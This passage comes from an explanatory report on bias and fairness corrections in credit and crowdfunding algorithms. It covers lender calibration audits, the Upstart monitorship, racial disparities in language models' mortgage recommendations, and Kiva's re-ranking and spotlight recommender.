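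The platform's real model might not make the same errors, so the researchers also looked at the interest rates the platform had charged. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. Since the platform charges more when it expects more risk, its model probably made the same errors.

When the researchers added the estimated race and gender to their model, it became calibrated for every group. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error. Race and gender corrected the level of predicted risk for each group but hardly helped the model rank borrowers, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed the miscalibration.

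The researchers then estimated what would happen if the platform used the group-aware model:

| Applicants | Approval rate | Average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Down 3 points | Up 0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | Up about 1 point | Little change |
| Men | Down 0.5 points | Up 0.3 points |
| Women | Up 1.5 points | Little change |

For a Black borrower with the group's average loan of $8,668, the higher rate would cost about $3.50 a month, or $128 over three years. The fall in approvals could matter more, since it would mean nearly 700 fewer offers among the 22,819 Black applicants in the later data. Some of those applicants would have defaulted and damaged their credit records, while others would have repaid, and the audit can't show how much each outcome would matter to them.

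Women's average interest rate would hardly change under the gender-aware model, even though the blind model overestimates their risk. The newly approved women would probably be riskier than the average female borrower, so their higher rates would offset reductions for the others. Coots and colleagues present all these figures as an illustration, because US law forbids lenders to use a gender-aware model.

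### How far the result reaches

The evidence that this platform mispriced loans is strong, because the returns and the default rates of people charged the same APR both support it, and neither check depends on the other's assumptions. However, both rely on estimated race, and errors in the estimates could hide part of the true gap. BISG also uses addresses, so some of the measured gap could reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

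The period also matters because three-year loans from 2019 came due during the pandemic, which the platform couldn't have foreseen. If the pandemic hit Black borrowers' incomes harder, some of the shortfall was bad luck, and an audit of another year might find a smaller one. Still, Coots and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors in other credit data. Consumer credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers, business credit scores underestimate it for minority owners, and scores for people with poor credit overestimate women's risk.

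The audit covers only pricing, because the profit test does not detect unfair refusals and the 2019 records leave out applicants who were refused. A dispute over another lender, Upstart, was mainly about approvals.

### The college on the application

Upstart's risk model uses education and employment as well as credit records, which the company presents as a way to lend to people with short credit histories. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes a test of whether the model penalises graduates of colleges that serve mainly Black or Hispanic students. The title refers to redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages to Black neighbourhoods.

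The Center, a nonprofit staffed by former US consumer-finance officials, invented a 24-year-old analyst in New York who earned $50,000 and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. It requested rates from Upstart with different colleges on the application and published three of the results, for five-year loans:

| University | APR | Upfront fee | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
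| New Mexico State, with many Hispanic students | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard, historically Black | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. Upstart takes the fee out of the $30,000, so the Howard graduate would also have $729 less to put towards the old debt.

Upstart co-founder Paul Gu disputed the test in *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending*. He wrote that one person had applied 26 times over two and a half months, that this person's credit report had changed during that time, and that the Center had picked the three results that best suited its argument. Upstart said its model had also changed during the test, according to Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College*.

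These objections are serious because, with one application per college, a change in the credit report could look like an effect of the college. The Center wrote that its other results were consistent with the three it published, but readers can't check this without seeing all 26. Applying several times for each college, in random order, would have separated the effect of the college from the effect of the date.

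Gu also wrote that Upstart's model approved 46% more graduates of schools such as Howard than a traditional model would, at APRs 18% lower. This could be true even if the Center was right, because Gu was comparing Upstart with lenders that rely on credit scores, while the Center was comparing two of Upstart's own customers. If a traditional lender would charge a Howard graduate 26%, Upstart's 21.3% would be 18% lower but still five points above what an identical NYU graduate would pay Upstart. The Center objected that comparisons like Gu's can't isolate the effect of education.

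### What Upstart changed

Upstart's model grouped colleges, partly by their students' average admission test scores, rather than scoring each college individually. Senator Warren's office warned that this could disadvantage Black and Hispanic borrowers, who are more likely to attend colleges with low average scores. In 2020 Upstart dropped the test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes.

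It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates earn $40,000 on average at these colleges and $50,000 at the others. If graduates of one of these colleges earn $44,000, which is 10% above the $40,000 average, the model treats them as if they earned $55,000, which is 10% above the average at the others. Nobody has published a test of how much this changed loan offers.

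In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm got access to Upstart's model and data and published four reports.

### The monitor's findings

Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default, or to repay early and so pay investors less interest. The platform converts these predictions into an APR. If the APR exceeds the highest rate that any of its lending partners allows, the applicant gets no loan. Overestimating an applicant's risk can therefore lead to a refusal as well as a high APR.

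Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) compares approval rates without adjusting for credit risk, because a standard credit variable can itself cause an avoidable gap in approvals. The monitor required a search for a better model when a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. Black applicants' ratio relative to White applicants was below this threshold. Women's ratio was unfavourable but above 0.90, and Hispanic and Asian applicants did better than White applicants. By early 2022, Hispanic applicants' ratio had also become unfavourable but was still above 0.90. The public reports omit the exact ratios.

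Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher APRs, but the gaps were below the monitor's threshold of 0.3 standard deviations. The Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) summarised this as a finding of no pricing disparities, which is a slight overstatement.

The monitor found no sign that any single variable, including education, served mainly as a stand-in for race, national origin or sex, but it could not rule out that combinations of variables did so inside the model. According to National Mortgage News, Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity.

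The approval gap is consistent with the results of Coots and colleagues, because a lender can refuse Black applicants more often and still underestimate the risk of those it accepts. But the two audits lead to opposite recommendations. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, correcting the risk estimates would reduce approvals of Black applicants and so worsen the ratio that Upstart's monitor wanted to improve. Relman Colfax did not publish a calibration check by race, so its reports don't show whether Upstart's model had the same error.

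### The search for another model

In a November 2020 letter, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, had also required Upstart to look into models with smaller gaps. The monitor ran its own search by dropping variables and changing the model's settings. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes two of the resulting models, Model 2 and Model 4, both of which would approve more Black applicants.

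| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratio, Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Investors' yearly return | 0.45 points lower | 1.27 points lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would gain directly from either model, while the banks and investors that fund the loans would earn less. The estimates of lost profit are probably too high, because they assume Upstart's original model is right about every borrower. The monitor found this model overpredicted defaults, and the estimates leave out refused applicants who would have repaid. Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default.

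The monitor favoured Model 2 and did not recommend Model 4 because it had set a limit on extra error. The average error of Upstart's model varied by about 10 points depending on the loans used to test it, so the monitor accepted any alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher. Model 4 exceeded that limit, but the monitor didn't rule it out entirely because its extra error was within a looser limit of 20 points.

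Upstart rejected this rule. In a hypothetical example, its model has an average error of 1,000 points and an alternative has 1,005, which is close enough under the monitor's rule. But if both models are tested on the same loans and the alternative does worse by about five points every time, Upstart can show that the alternative is reliably less accurate. Upstart's method is the better way to tell which model predicts more accurately, but it doesn't show whether a five-point difference matters to anyone.

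The monitor used loans from before December 2018 to train a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative with smaller gaps. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That suggests small differences in testing can disappear in use. The evidence is limited because the monitor chose which variables to drop using data up to 2021, which gave the alternative some advantage from later data.

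Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, and Model 2 never went into use. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) records that Upstart had by then adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. The monitor warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely switch, because it built its existing model to maximize accuracy. Upstart said its own, stricter method could still narrow the gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

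### Language models that approve mortgages

Language models are easier to audit in one respect, because researchers can give them thousands of applications without a lender's permission. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race and credit score. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

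The audited model recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical White applicants. The gaps were widest for people with low credit scores and for risky loans. When the researchers instructed the model to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap almost disappeared.

In later work, Bowen and colleagues found similar gaps across several generations of language models from three developers. The August 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, also signals race through names and locations, and simple changes to the instructions again reduced the gaps with few drawbacks. When the models were given no sign of race, their recommendations closely followed the decisions of real lenders.

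Instructions worked less well in *Hidden in the Reasons*, a newer test by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026). They used 8,373 mortgage applications from 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave the models each application twice, once unchanged and once with the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income replaced by those of a mostly White area with a similar income level in the same city region. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and neither version mentioned the applicant's race.

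The researchers tested four small open models and compared refusals separately for three groups of neighbourhoods in five states, which makes 15 comparisons per model:

| Model | Comparisons with significantly more refusals for the minority area | Example: refusal rates, minority area and White area |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15 of 15 | 54.7% and 34.0% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance, a version of Llama adapted for finance | 13 of 15 | 50.4% and 37.3% (Hispanic, New York) |
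| Qwen2.5 | 11 of 15 | 68.7% and 62.5% (Black, New York) |
| Mistral | 2 of 15 | 49.8% and 47.5% (Black, Illinois) |

The researchers also tried three extra instructions. One asked for fair decisions that comply with the law, another told the model to ignore the neighbourhood's racial makeup, and the third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner. None consistently narrowed the gaps, and in some cases the gaps widened.

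Instructions may have worked better for Bowen and colleagues than for Agarwal and colleagues because the models differed. Agarwal and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and small models tend to follow instructions less reliably. The type of racial signal probably doesn't explain the difference, since Bowen and colleagues' later tests also included locations. Whatever the cause, a lender has to test an instruction on the model it uses. It could also leave the neighbourhood's minority share out of the application so that the model can't respond to it.

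These gaps are a poor guide to the size of gaps in the mortgage market. Real lenders had refused every application in the test, so the models were given weak or borderline cases, where Bowen and colleagues also found the widest gaps. The applications included no credit scores, so the neighbourhood may have had more influence than it would in a complete file.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons the models gave for refusing applications. US lenders choose these reasons from a standard list, such as too much debt or missing documents, and applicants need them to know what to fix before reapplying. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. Llama 3.1 gave an average of 2.46 reasons for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 2.27 for the versions from White neighbourhoods, or about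 one extra reason for every five refusals.

Mistral showed the same pattern in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although it refused both versions about equally often. Across the models, the instructions against bias widened the gap in the use of "Other", the vaguest reason on the list and the hardest to contest. The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, so an applicant who relied on them might fix the wrong problem.

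## How do ranking and recommendation change who gets funded?

Visitors to a crowdfunding site see only a few of its open campaigns, and they can't fund the ones they don't see. The site's ranking determines each campaign's exposure, or how often visitors see it. Many sites use a recommender, software that picks campaigns for each visitor, usually by learning from what people funded before. A recommender can turn a small preference among backers into a large gap in funding.

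Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors a month and shows each one a single campaign. Groups A and B each launch 25 equally good campaigns every month, and a campaign needs nine pledges to reach its goal. A's campaigns get pledges from 6% of the visitors who see them, and B's from 5%. The site splits its visitors equally between the groups in the first month, and after that in proportion to the pledges each group received the month before.

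| Month | Visitors who see A | Visitors who see B | Pledges per campaign, A | Pledges per campaign, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5,455 | 4,545 | 13.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 5,902 | 4,098 | 14.2 | 8.2 |

By the third month, the average campaign from B misses its goal, although visitors like B's campaigns as much as they did at the start. Total pledges rise only from 550 to 559, so the site hardly benefits. If every campaign gets its group's average and the site, like Kickstarter, collects money only for campaigns that reach their goal, it collects just 354 pledges in the third month.

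The site mistakenly counted pledges without allowing for how many people saw each campaign. If it used pledges per view, the split would stay at 5,455 to 4,545. But sorting campaigns strictly by rate can still produce a large gap, even when the rates are correct, because the order doesn't reflect how close the rates are. If the top half of the page gets 80% of the views and A's campaigns fill it, A receives 480 pledges and B receives 100. This can happen without data on group membership, since a photograph or another proxy can be enough.

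### Staff picks on Kickstarter

Bai and colleagues also studied Kickstarter's staff picks, which make a project more visible. When their Migration Fear Index was low, minority creators' projects were as likely to be picked as White creators' projects. For each standard deviation that the index rose, minority projects became about 0.6 percentage points less likely to be picked, relative to White creators' projects. The index moved by more than four standard deviations around Donald Trump's first campaign and early presidency, so the gap could have exceeded two percentage points when the index was highest. Only about 10% of all projects are staff picks.

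Bai and colleagues suggest that minority projects may have gained less early support in tense periods, and that an algorithm reinforced this. This resembles the example above, but Kickstarter's staff choose their picks by hand. An algorithm may have affected which projects they noticed, or they may have judged the projects differently, and the data don't show which. Staff picks don't account for the wider success gap in tense periods, which remained when the researchers excluded every staff-picked project.

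Researchers can rarely test a ranking algorithm directly because platforms keep the code private. DonorsChoose, a charity site where American teachers raise money for classroom supplies, gave Anja Lambrecht and Prasad Vana full access to the code that orders its search results. They concluded that ranking algorithms can help those most in need without hurting a platform's commercial interests, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Could Algorithms Create a Win-Win for Both Society and Crowdfunding Platforms?*

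Lauren Rhue and Jessica Clark (2020), cited in *Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2023), simulated changes to the thresholds an algorithm uses to make decisions on a crowdfunding platform. They found a tension between fairness and the platform's main business results.

Suppose a platform features projects with at least a 70% predicted chance of success, and lowers this threshold to 60% for creators it seldom features. About 65% of the added projects would succeed, so the platform would earn less than if it gave those places to projects above 70%. But the predictions are based on data from when these creators had little exposure, and featuring a project can raise its chances. A simulation that kept the predictions fixed would therefore overstate the lost earnings.

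### Photographs on Kiva

Kiva's lenders choose borrowers from pages with prominent photographs. The June 2026 version of *Smiles in Profiles* covers about 421,000 Kiva campaigns from 2006 to 2016, which raised an average of $108 a day. Software estimated each borrower's gender, age and race from the photograph. Men raised about $30 a day less than women, a gap of roughly 25%, compared with 32% in the 2023 version. Older borrowers raised $57 a day less than younger ones, and Black borrowers raised $12 a day less than others.

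Athey and colleagues separate a borrower's "type", such as age or gender, from the "style" of the photograph, which the borrower can change. They compared campaigns while accounting for the loan, the country and the other loans on offer that week. Smiling borrowers raised more per day, while those who wore sunglasses or appeared in "body-shots", in which the body fills much of the picture, raised less. In the paper's 2023 version, the software classified 77% of women and 33% of men as smiling.

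Photo style didn't help predict default, so this result gives lenders no financial reason to prefer smiling borrowers. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because only 5% of the loans defaulted and none of the other data helped much with prediction either.

### The experiment with generated faces

A borrower who smiles may also have better lighting or a more appealing story. To isolate the effect of the smile, Athey and colleagues created faces with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained together in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. They made eight versions of each of 20 stock photographs, one for each combination of man or woman, smiling or not, and body shot or not.

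They showed each of 410 people six pairs of invented loan requests and asked which request in each pair they would rather fund. The two faces in a pair came from different stock photographs, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of each feature from the appeal of the original face. The logistic formula described earlier converts each feature's effect, *β*, into the chance that someone prefers a profile with that feature to an identical one without it. For a smile, *β* was 0.298, so people would choose the smiling version about 57% of the time. For a man instead of a woman, *β* was −0.385, so people would choose the male version about 40% of the time, or 32% less often than the female one. Body shots also seemed to make people less likely to choose a profile, but this effect was less certain.

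In a second experiment, with 436 people, the researchers added real borrowers to the choices and promised to lend $10 to one the participant selected. When choosing between the same face with and without sunglasses, people picked the one with sunglasses 39% of the time. With ordinary glasses, the figure was 44%. Age had no clear effect, although older borrowers raised much less on Kiva. Their lower totals may be partly due to their photographs, as photo style accounted for about $19 of a $40 gap in one of the researchers' models.

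The participants had all given to charity in the past year, but they probably weren't Kiva lenders. They had to choose one of the two profiles, so the experiments show which borrowers people prefer, but not whether better photographs would bring in more money overall.

### Coaching borrowers or promoting photographs

Athey and colleagues used these preferences to simulate different policies. Each simulated lender saw ten borrowers and either chose one or left. The researchers measured inequality between borrowers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 if a few people receive nearly everything.

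| Policy | Inequality (Gini) | Lenders who fund someone | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show borrowers at random | 0.59 | 64% | Baseline |
| Promote profiles that already have appealing photographs | 0.74 | Much higher | Wider |
| Coach borrowers to take better photographs | Much lower | Much higher | Slightly narrower |
| Show men first | Slightly lower | Much lower | Much narrower |
| Show five borrowers instead of ten | Slightly lower | Much lower | Slightly narrower |

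Promotion helps borrowers who already have appealing photographs, many of whom belong to groups that lenders favour anyway. At the 2023 smiling rates, 77 of 100 women and 33 of 100 men would be smiling. If the platform promoted only the smiling borrowers from this group of 200, 70% of those promoted would be women.

Coaching changes which borrowers have an appealing photograph. The researchers assumed that three-quarters of the borrowers who weren't following the advice would start. In the same pool, 94 women and 83 men would then be smiling, and the gender gap in smiling would fall from 44 to 11 percentage points.

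The 2023 version suggested that coaching could narrow the gender gap substantially, but the newer simulations show only a small effect. The newer result is more plausible. Photo style accounted for only about $4 of a $27 daily gap between men and women, so lenders would still prefer women if everyone smiled.

Coaching may also work less well in practice than in the simulation. Dark hair was one of the four features that counted as appealing, and a platform couldn't reasonably ask borrowers to change their hair colour. On Kiva, only smiles that looked genuine were associated with more funding. The simulation also assumes that lenders' preferences stay the same. The researchers support this assumption with their finding that smiling had a similar effect before and after Kiva redesigned its website, but that doesn't show how lenders would react if nearly everyone smiled.

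Promotion is the greater concern for platforms that use recommenders. The 2023 version notes that a recommender trained on past funding would probably promote appealing photographs without being designed to, if it could use image features.

### Re-ranking

A platform can also correct the list after the recommender has produced it. Re-ranking reorders a recommendation list to give some items more exposure. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, tested this with Kiva loans from eight regions of the world. Their method builds a new list one loan at a time, always adding the loan with the highest value of

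*P*(*v* | *u*) + *λ* × *τ* × *P*(*d* | *u*) × *N*.

*P*(*v* | *u*) is the recommender's estimate of how much lender *u* will like loan *v*. The rest is a bonus for loans from a region *d* that isn't in the list yet. *N* is 1 for those loans and 0 for all others. *P*(*d* | *u*) is the weight given to the region, which is 1/8 if all regions count equally. The platform sets *λ* to control the size of the bonus, and *τ* measures how open the lender is to variety.

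Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and *τ* is 1, so the bonus is 0.1, and the list has room for three loans.

| Loan | Region | Predicted interest | Place before re-ranking | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Africa | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Uganda | Africa | 0.48 | 2 | Not shown |
| Philippines | Asia | 0.45 | 3 | 2 |
| Moldova | Eastern Europe | 0.40 | Not shown | 3 |

Once the Kenyan loan is in the list, African loans lose their bonus. The Philippine loan, with a score of 0.55, then ranks above the Ugandan loan, which still has 0.48. The Moldovan loan scores 0.50 and takes the last place in the list.

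The personalised version calculates *τ* from the lender's history as −Σ *I* log *I*, where *I* is each region's share of her past lending. If she has lent only in Africa, *τ* is 0 and her list doesn't change. If she has split her lending equally between two regions, *τ* is 0.69 and the bonus is 0.069. The Moldovan loan then scores 0.469, so the Ugandan loan stays in the list, but below the Philippine one.

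Without re-ranking, the average list in Liu and Burke's Kiva test covered 34% of the eight regions, or fewer than three. Asia had 25% of the available loan types but 38% of the recommendations, while Oceania had 2% of the loan types and 0.2% of the recommendations. Re-ranking raised coverage to about 70%, or between five and six regions, with a 5% loss in ranking accuracy. Personalising the re-ranking bonus made almost no difference.

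The loss of accuracy looks small, but the recommender wasn't very accurate to begin with. Kiva loans disappear once they are fully funded, so few people lend to any one borrower, and Liu and Burke had to combine similar loans into types to have enough data. The accuracy measure also counts a recommendation as wrong if the lender didn't fund that type of loan, even if she never saw it, so the true loss could be smaller.

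Coverage is also a crude measure of fairness. Africa had 15 times as many loan types as Oceania, so if each region got one place, each African loan would get much less exposure than each Oceanian one. The test used past records, so it can't show whether lenders would have funded the loans that re-ranking added.

### Several goals in one list

Funding on Kiva is unequal across sectors as well as regions. Sarkar and Alvari (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms*, studied 143,856 loans from 2010 to 2014, which took 12.5 days on average to receive full funding. Retail loans took about four days longer than other loans, and arts loans about six days less, after accounting for the loan's features and the economy of the borrower's country. Adding fairness constraints to the models of funding time reduced their accuracy only slightly.

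Correcting a gap between regions can widen a gap between sectors. If the Ugandan loan in the example is for a shop and the Moldovan one is for an artist, re-ranking by region removes a loan in a sector where loans already take longer to fund.

Later methods therefore handle several goals at once. In *Opportunistic Multi-Aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-Ranking*, Nasim Sonboli and colleagues (2020) estimate how open each lender is to variety in each loan feature. Someone who lends to many sectors but only in Africa could then be shown a wider range of sectors without a wider range of regions.

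*Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (2022) treats fair recommendation as a problem of combining conflicting preferences, as in an election. Each fairness goal has an "agent", a program that tracks how far recent lists have fallen short of it. When a lender arrives, the system chooses which agents will influence her list, based on how far short each goal has fallen and how well it suits her interests. It then combines those agents' rankings with the recommender's, for example by a voting rule.

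Suppose recent lists have reached 90% of the target for retail loans but only 60% of the target for African loans. The agent for African loans would then have more influence over the next lists, until the two goals were about equally close to their targets. No single list has to meet every goal, because later lists can make up for a shortfall. The researchers tested the method in simulations. People still have to choose the goals and targets.

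### What Kiva's staff wanted

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues asked nine Kiva employees from five departments what a fair recommender would do. In workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, the employees designed search results for new lenders and recommendation emails for existing ones. Their goals often conflicted:

- **Equal visibility and lenders' freedom.** One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" and preferred to give lenders good filters and let them decide which borrowers deserved help.
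- **Variety and returning lenders.** Recommending loans similar to those a lender has funded before may keep her coming back, which brings in money for more borrowers. But some employees feared that lenders would never see anything new.
- **Emotional connection and bias.** Photographs help lenders see borrowers as people, but one employee thought that a large, smiling face gave a borrower an unfair advantage.
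- **Context and simplicity.** Lenders need to know something about the borrower's country and circumstances, but many don't read long explanations.

The employees doubted that equal outcomes would be enough, because loans differ in size and purpose and treating them all alike could itself be unfair. One employee wasn't sure that equal funding speed would measure fairness, and pointed out that a funded loan is good for the borrower but may seem unfair to the lender if the borrower doesn't repay. The employees also cared about whether the site portrays borrowers with dignity and whether lenders understand how it chooses loans, which funding rates can't measure.

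Staff in each workshop agreed on three indicators to track. The most popular were the number of lenders who become regular users, and the funding rates of loans that are about to expire or nearly funded. Nobody could say how to combine the indicators into one score, or how improving one would affect the others. The researchers plan to build a dashboard that shows several indicators side by side, so that staff can discuss the trade-offs. No borrowers or lenders took part, so the study reflects only what staff believe those groups would want.

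### The system Kiva runs

*A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*, by Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, some of whom worked for Kiva, describes the system that Kiva was using in 2022. The website showed loans in themed rows of 11 to 20, such as loans to groups or loans that were almost funded. Software chose ten of about 20 possible rows and their order. A row of personal recommendations, based on the lender's history, usually came first. Kiva ordered the loans in the other rows by popularity, which could create the kind of feedback in the example at the start.

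A bandit algorithm orders the rows. It estimates how often visitors add a loan from each row to their basket, and how uncertain each estimate is. For each visit, it draws a plausible rate at random for every row and puts the rows with the highest draws first. A row with little data has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes ranks high and collects more data. This protects new rows from staying at the bottom after a bad start, but it doesn't protect individual loans within a row.

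Most Kiva loans receive full funding within four days. The rest tend to get little attention until shortly before their 30-day deadline. To help them, a team trained 30 models, one for each day a loan can spend on the site, to predict whether the loan would still be short of its goal at the end of that day. Each day, the system draws 100 loans at random, favoring those with a higher risk of remaining unfunded. The 20 with the highest risk appear in a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva".

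In 2021, the team tested this row for 20 days with the bandit switched off. In second place, visitors saw either the new row or the row of group loans, which was normally the most successful after the personal recommendations. Visitors who hadn't logged in added loans to their baskets 126% more often from the new row than from the group row. For logged-in visitors, the difference was 38%. Activity in the other rows didn't change significantly, and Kiva kept the new row.

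This is better evidence than a simulation because real visitors made the choices. But Burke and colleagues measured additions to baskets, not completed loans or waiting times. They also didn't test Kiva's estimate that promoting neglected loans could fund another 2,000 a year. Kiva's lenders earn no interest and often want to help people whom others overlook, so Kickstarter's backers might respond less to a similar row.

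Kiva added a row instead of changing its existing algorithms, partly because regular lenders were used to how the other rows worked. By 2026 it was also personalising search results and emailing recommendations to lenders whose repaid money was ready to lend again.

The spotlight row selects loans by their risk of remaining unfunded and doesn't use the borrower's gender or region as a fairness target. Men's loans attract money more slowly, so men may have benefited from the row, but the published results don't break down the gains by group.

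## How can a biased model be corrected, and what does correction cost?

Kiva's spotlight row changed what lenders saw without changing their preferences. A platform or lender can also correct the prediction model by changing its training data, adding a fairness goal to its training, or using its scores differently. The right correction depends on why the groups' predictions differ. A correction meant to undo backers' prejudice could do harm if it hid a real difference in risk.

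### Giving past cases different weights

In the earlier example, the crowd funded 500 of A's 1,000 projects and 400 of B's 1,000, although the projects were equally good. A developer can bring both groups to the overall funding rate of 45% by making some training examples count more than others. Each funded project from B counts as 1.125 projects and each unfunded one as 0.917, while each funded project from A counts as 0.9 and each unfunded one as 1.1. A model trained on these weighted examples predicts 45% for both groups on average, even if its inputs reveal each project's group.

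*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a version of reweighting for equal opportunity. If the model approves too few of a group's positive examples, such as borrowers who repaid, the method gives those examples more weight. It relies on recorded outcomes to identify the positive examples, so it keeps some of the errors it is meant to correct.

Reweighting suits a success model whose labels reflect prejudice, but the weights above assume that prejudice explains the whole gap. If some of B's projects were weaker, the model would overrate them. Applying the same weights to accurate repayment records would make the model underestimate one group's risk.

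### Removing group information from the inputs

Fu and colleagues changed the model's inputs and kept the original repayment labels. Prosper doesn't record gender or race, so they treated an occupation as female if women held more than 75% of its jobs and as male if women held less than 25%. They used the same thresholds for the share of Black residents in a borrower's location. These cutoffs left 4,794 loans for gender and 7,716 for race.

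For each set, they trained an XGBoost model on 60% of the loans and tested it on the rest. The model did not use occupation or location. They treated the loans it rated safest as funded, up to the number it predicted would be repaid. They then applied their correction and retrained the model. The table gives the results before and after.

| Share of loans the model would fund | Female occupations | Male occupations | Black areas | Other areas |
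|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 60%, then 69% | 75%, then 69% | 70%, then 67% | 60%, then 67% |
| Loans that borrowers repaid | 71%, then 78% | 81%, then 77% | 79%, then 76% | 70%, then 77% |
| Loans that ended in default | 42%, then 55% | 59%, then 50% | 51%, then 49% | 42%, then 49% |

The uncorrected model favoured male occupations and Black areas. The correction nearly removed both gaps in overall funding, so the corrected model would fund fewer loans to Black areas. None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant, although the gap between defaulters in female and male occupations is still almost six points.

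The correction replaces each input with a version that has the same distribution in both groups. For a number such as income, it uses the borrower's rank within their own group. Someone who earns more than 70% of their group gets a value of 0.7 whether they work in a female or a male occupation, although the income at that rank is probably higher in male occupations. Among funded loans, borrowers in female occupations reported earning $3,306 a month on average, and those in male occupations $5,198.

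For a yes-or-no input, the method gives borrowers codes that are equally common in both groups. About 40% of the funded borrowers in female occupations owned a home, compared with 54% in male occupations. One solution for 100 borrowers from each group is:

| Code | Female occupations | Male occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 owners | 40 owners |
| 2 | 14 non-owners | 14 owners |
| 3 | 46 non-owners | 46 non-owners |

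The software randomly chooses which 14 people in each group get code 2. The code is a weaker indicator of home ownership than the original input was, but it gives no information about which group a person is in.

### A gap in the proof

Fu and colleagues present a proof that the corrected model must fund both groups at the same rate, but the proof doesn't apply to their method. It requires the inputs taken together to be independent of the group, which would make any score calculated from them independent too. Their method only makes each input independent of the group separately.

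Suppose a model has two inputs, whether someone owns a home and whether they are self-employed. In group A, half the borrowers are self-employed homeowners and half are neither. In group B, half own a home but aren't self-employed, and half are self-employed but don't own a home. Neither input alone identifies the group, because half of each group owns a home and half is self-employed. Together they identify it every time, because the two answers match for everyone in A and for no one in B. If 80% of A and 60% of B repay, a decision tree that uses both inputs can learn this difference. A lender with a 70% cut-off for predicted repayment would then approve everyone in A and no one in B.

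The method need not change these inputs, because each is already equally common in both groups. If it spread people evenly over four codes, the noise would hide group membership for half the borrowers, but the codes would still reveal it for the other half. Ranks can also reveal group membership. If income and debt rise together in one group but not in the other, someone with a high income rank and a low debt rank probably belongs to the second group.

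The proof in the paper's appendix shows that each input is independent of the group, but it doesn't cover combinations of inputs. According to the appendix, the method may only reduce dependence on the group for some inputs with more than two categories, such as employment status. A stricter method would rank each borrower's debt among people in the same group with similar incomes, then rank the next input among those with similar incomes and debts, and so on. This would need far more data.

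Fu and colleagues also argue that their method will usually equalise the two groups' funding rates among repayers and among defaulters. This can't hold exactly if the groups repay at different rates, and the table's figures imply that 62% of borrowers in female occupations repaid, against 73% in male ones. A group's overall funding rate is a weighted average of its rates among repayers and defaulters. Two groups with different repayment rates can therefore match on all three rates only if the model funds repayers and defaulters equally often, which is no better than guessing.

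The measured results don't depend on the proof. They show that the method nearly equalised funding on these loans, but results could differ with another dataset or a more flexible model.

### What the correction cost on Prosper

The correction lowered the AUC from 0.717 to 0.700 for the gender model and from 0.715 to 0.712 for the race model. Because the method is partly random, Fu and colleagues repeated it 500 times for each model. The average loss was 2.1% for gender and 0.5% for race, and investors' simulated gains did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the losses are small here because gender and race are only weakly related to the other inputs, to repayment, or to both.

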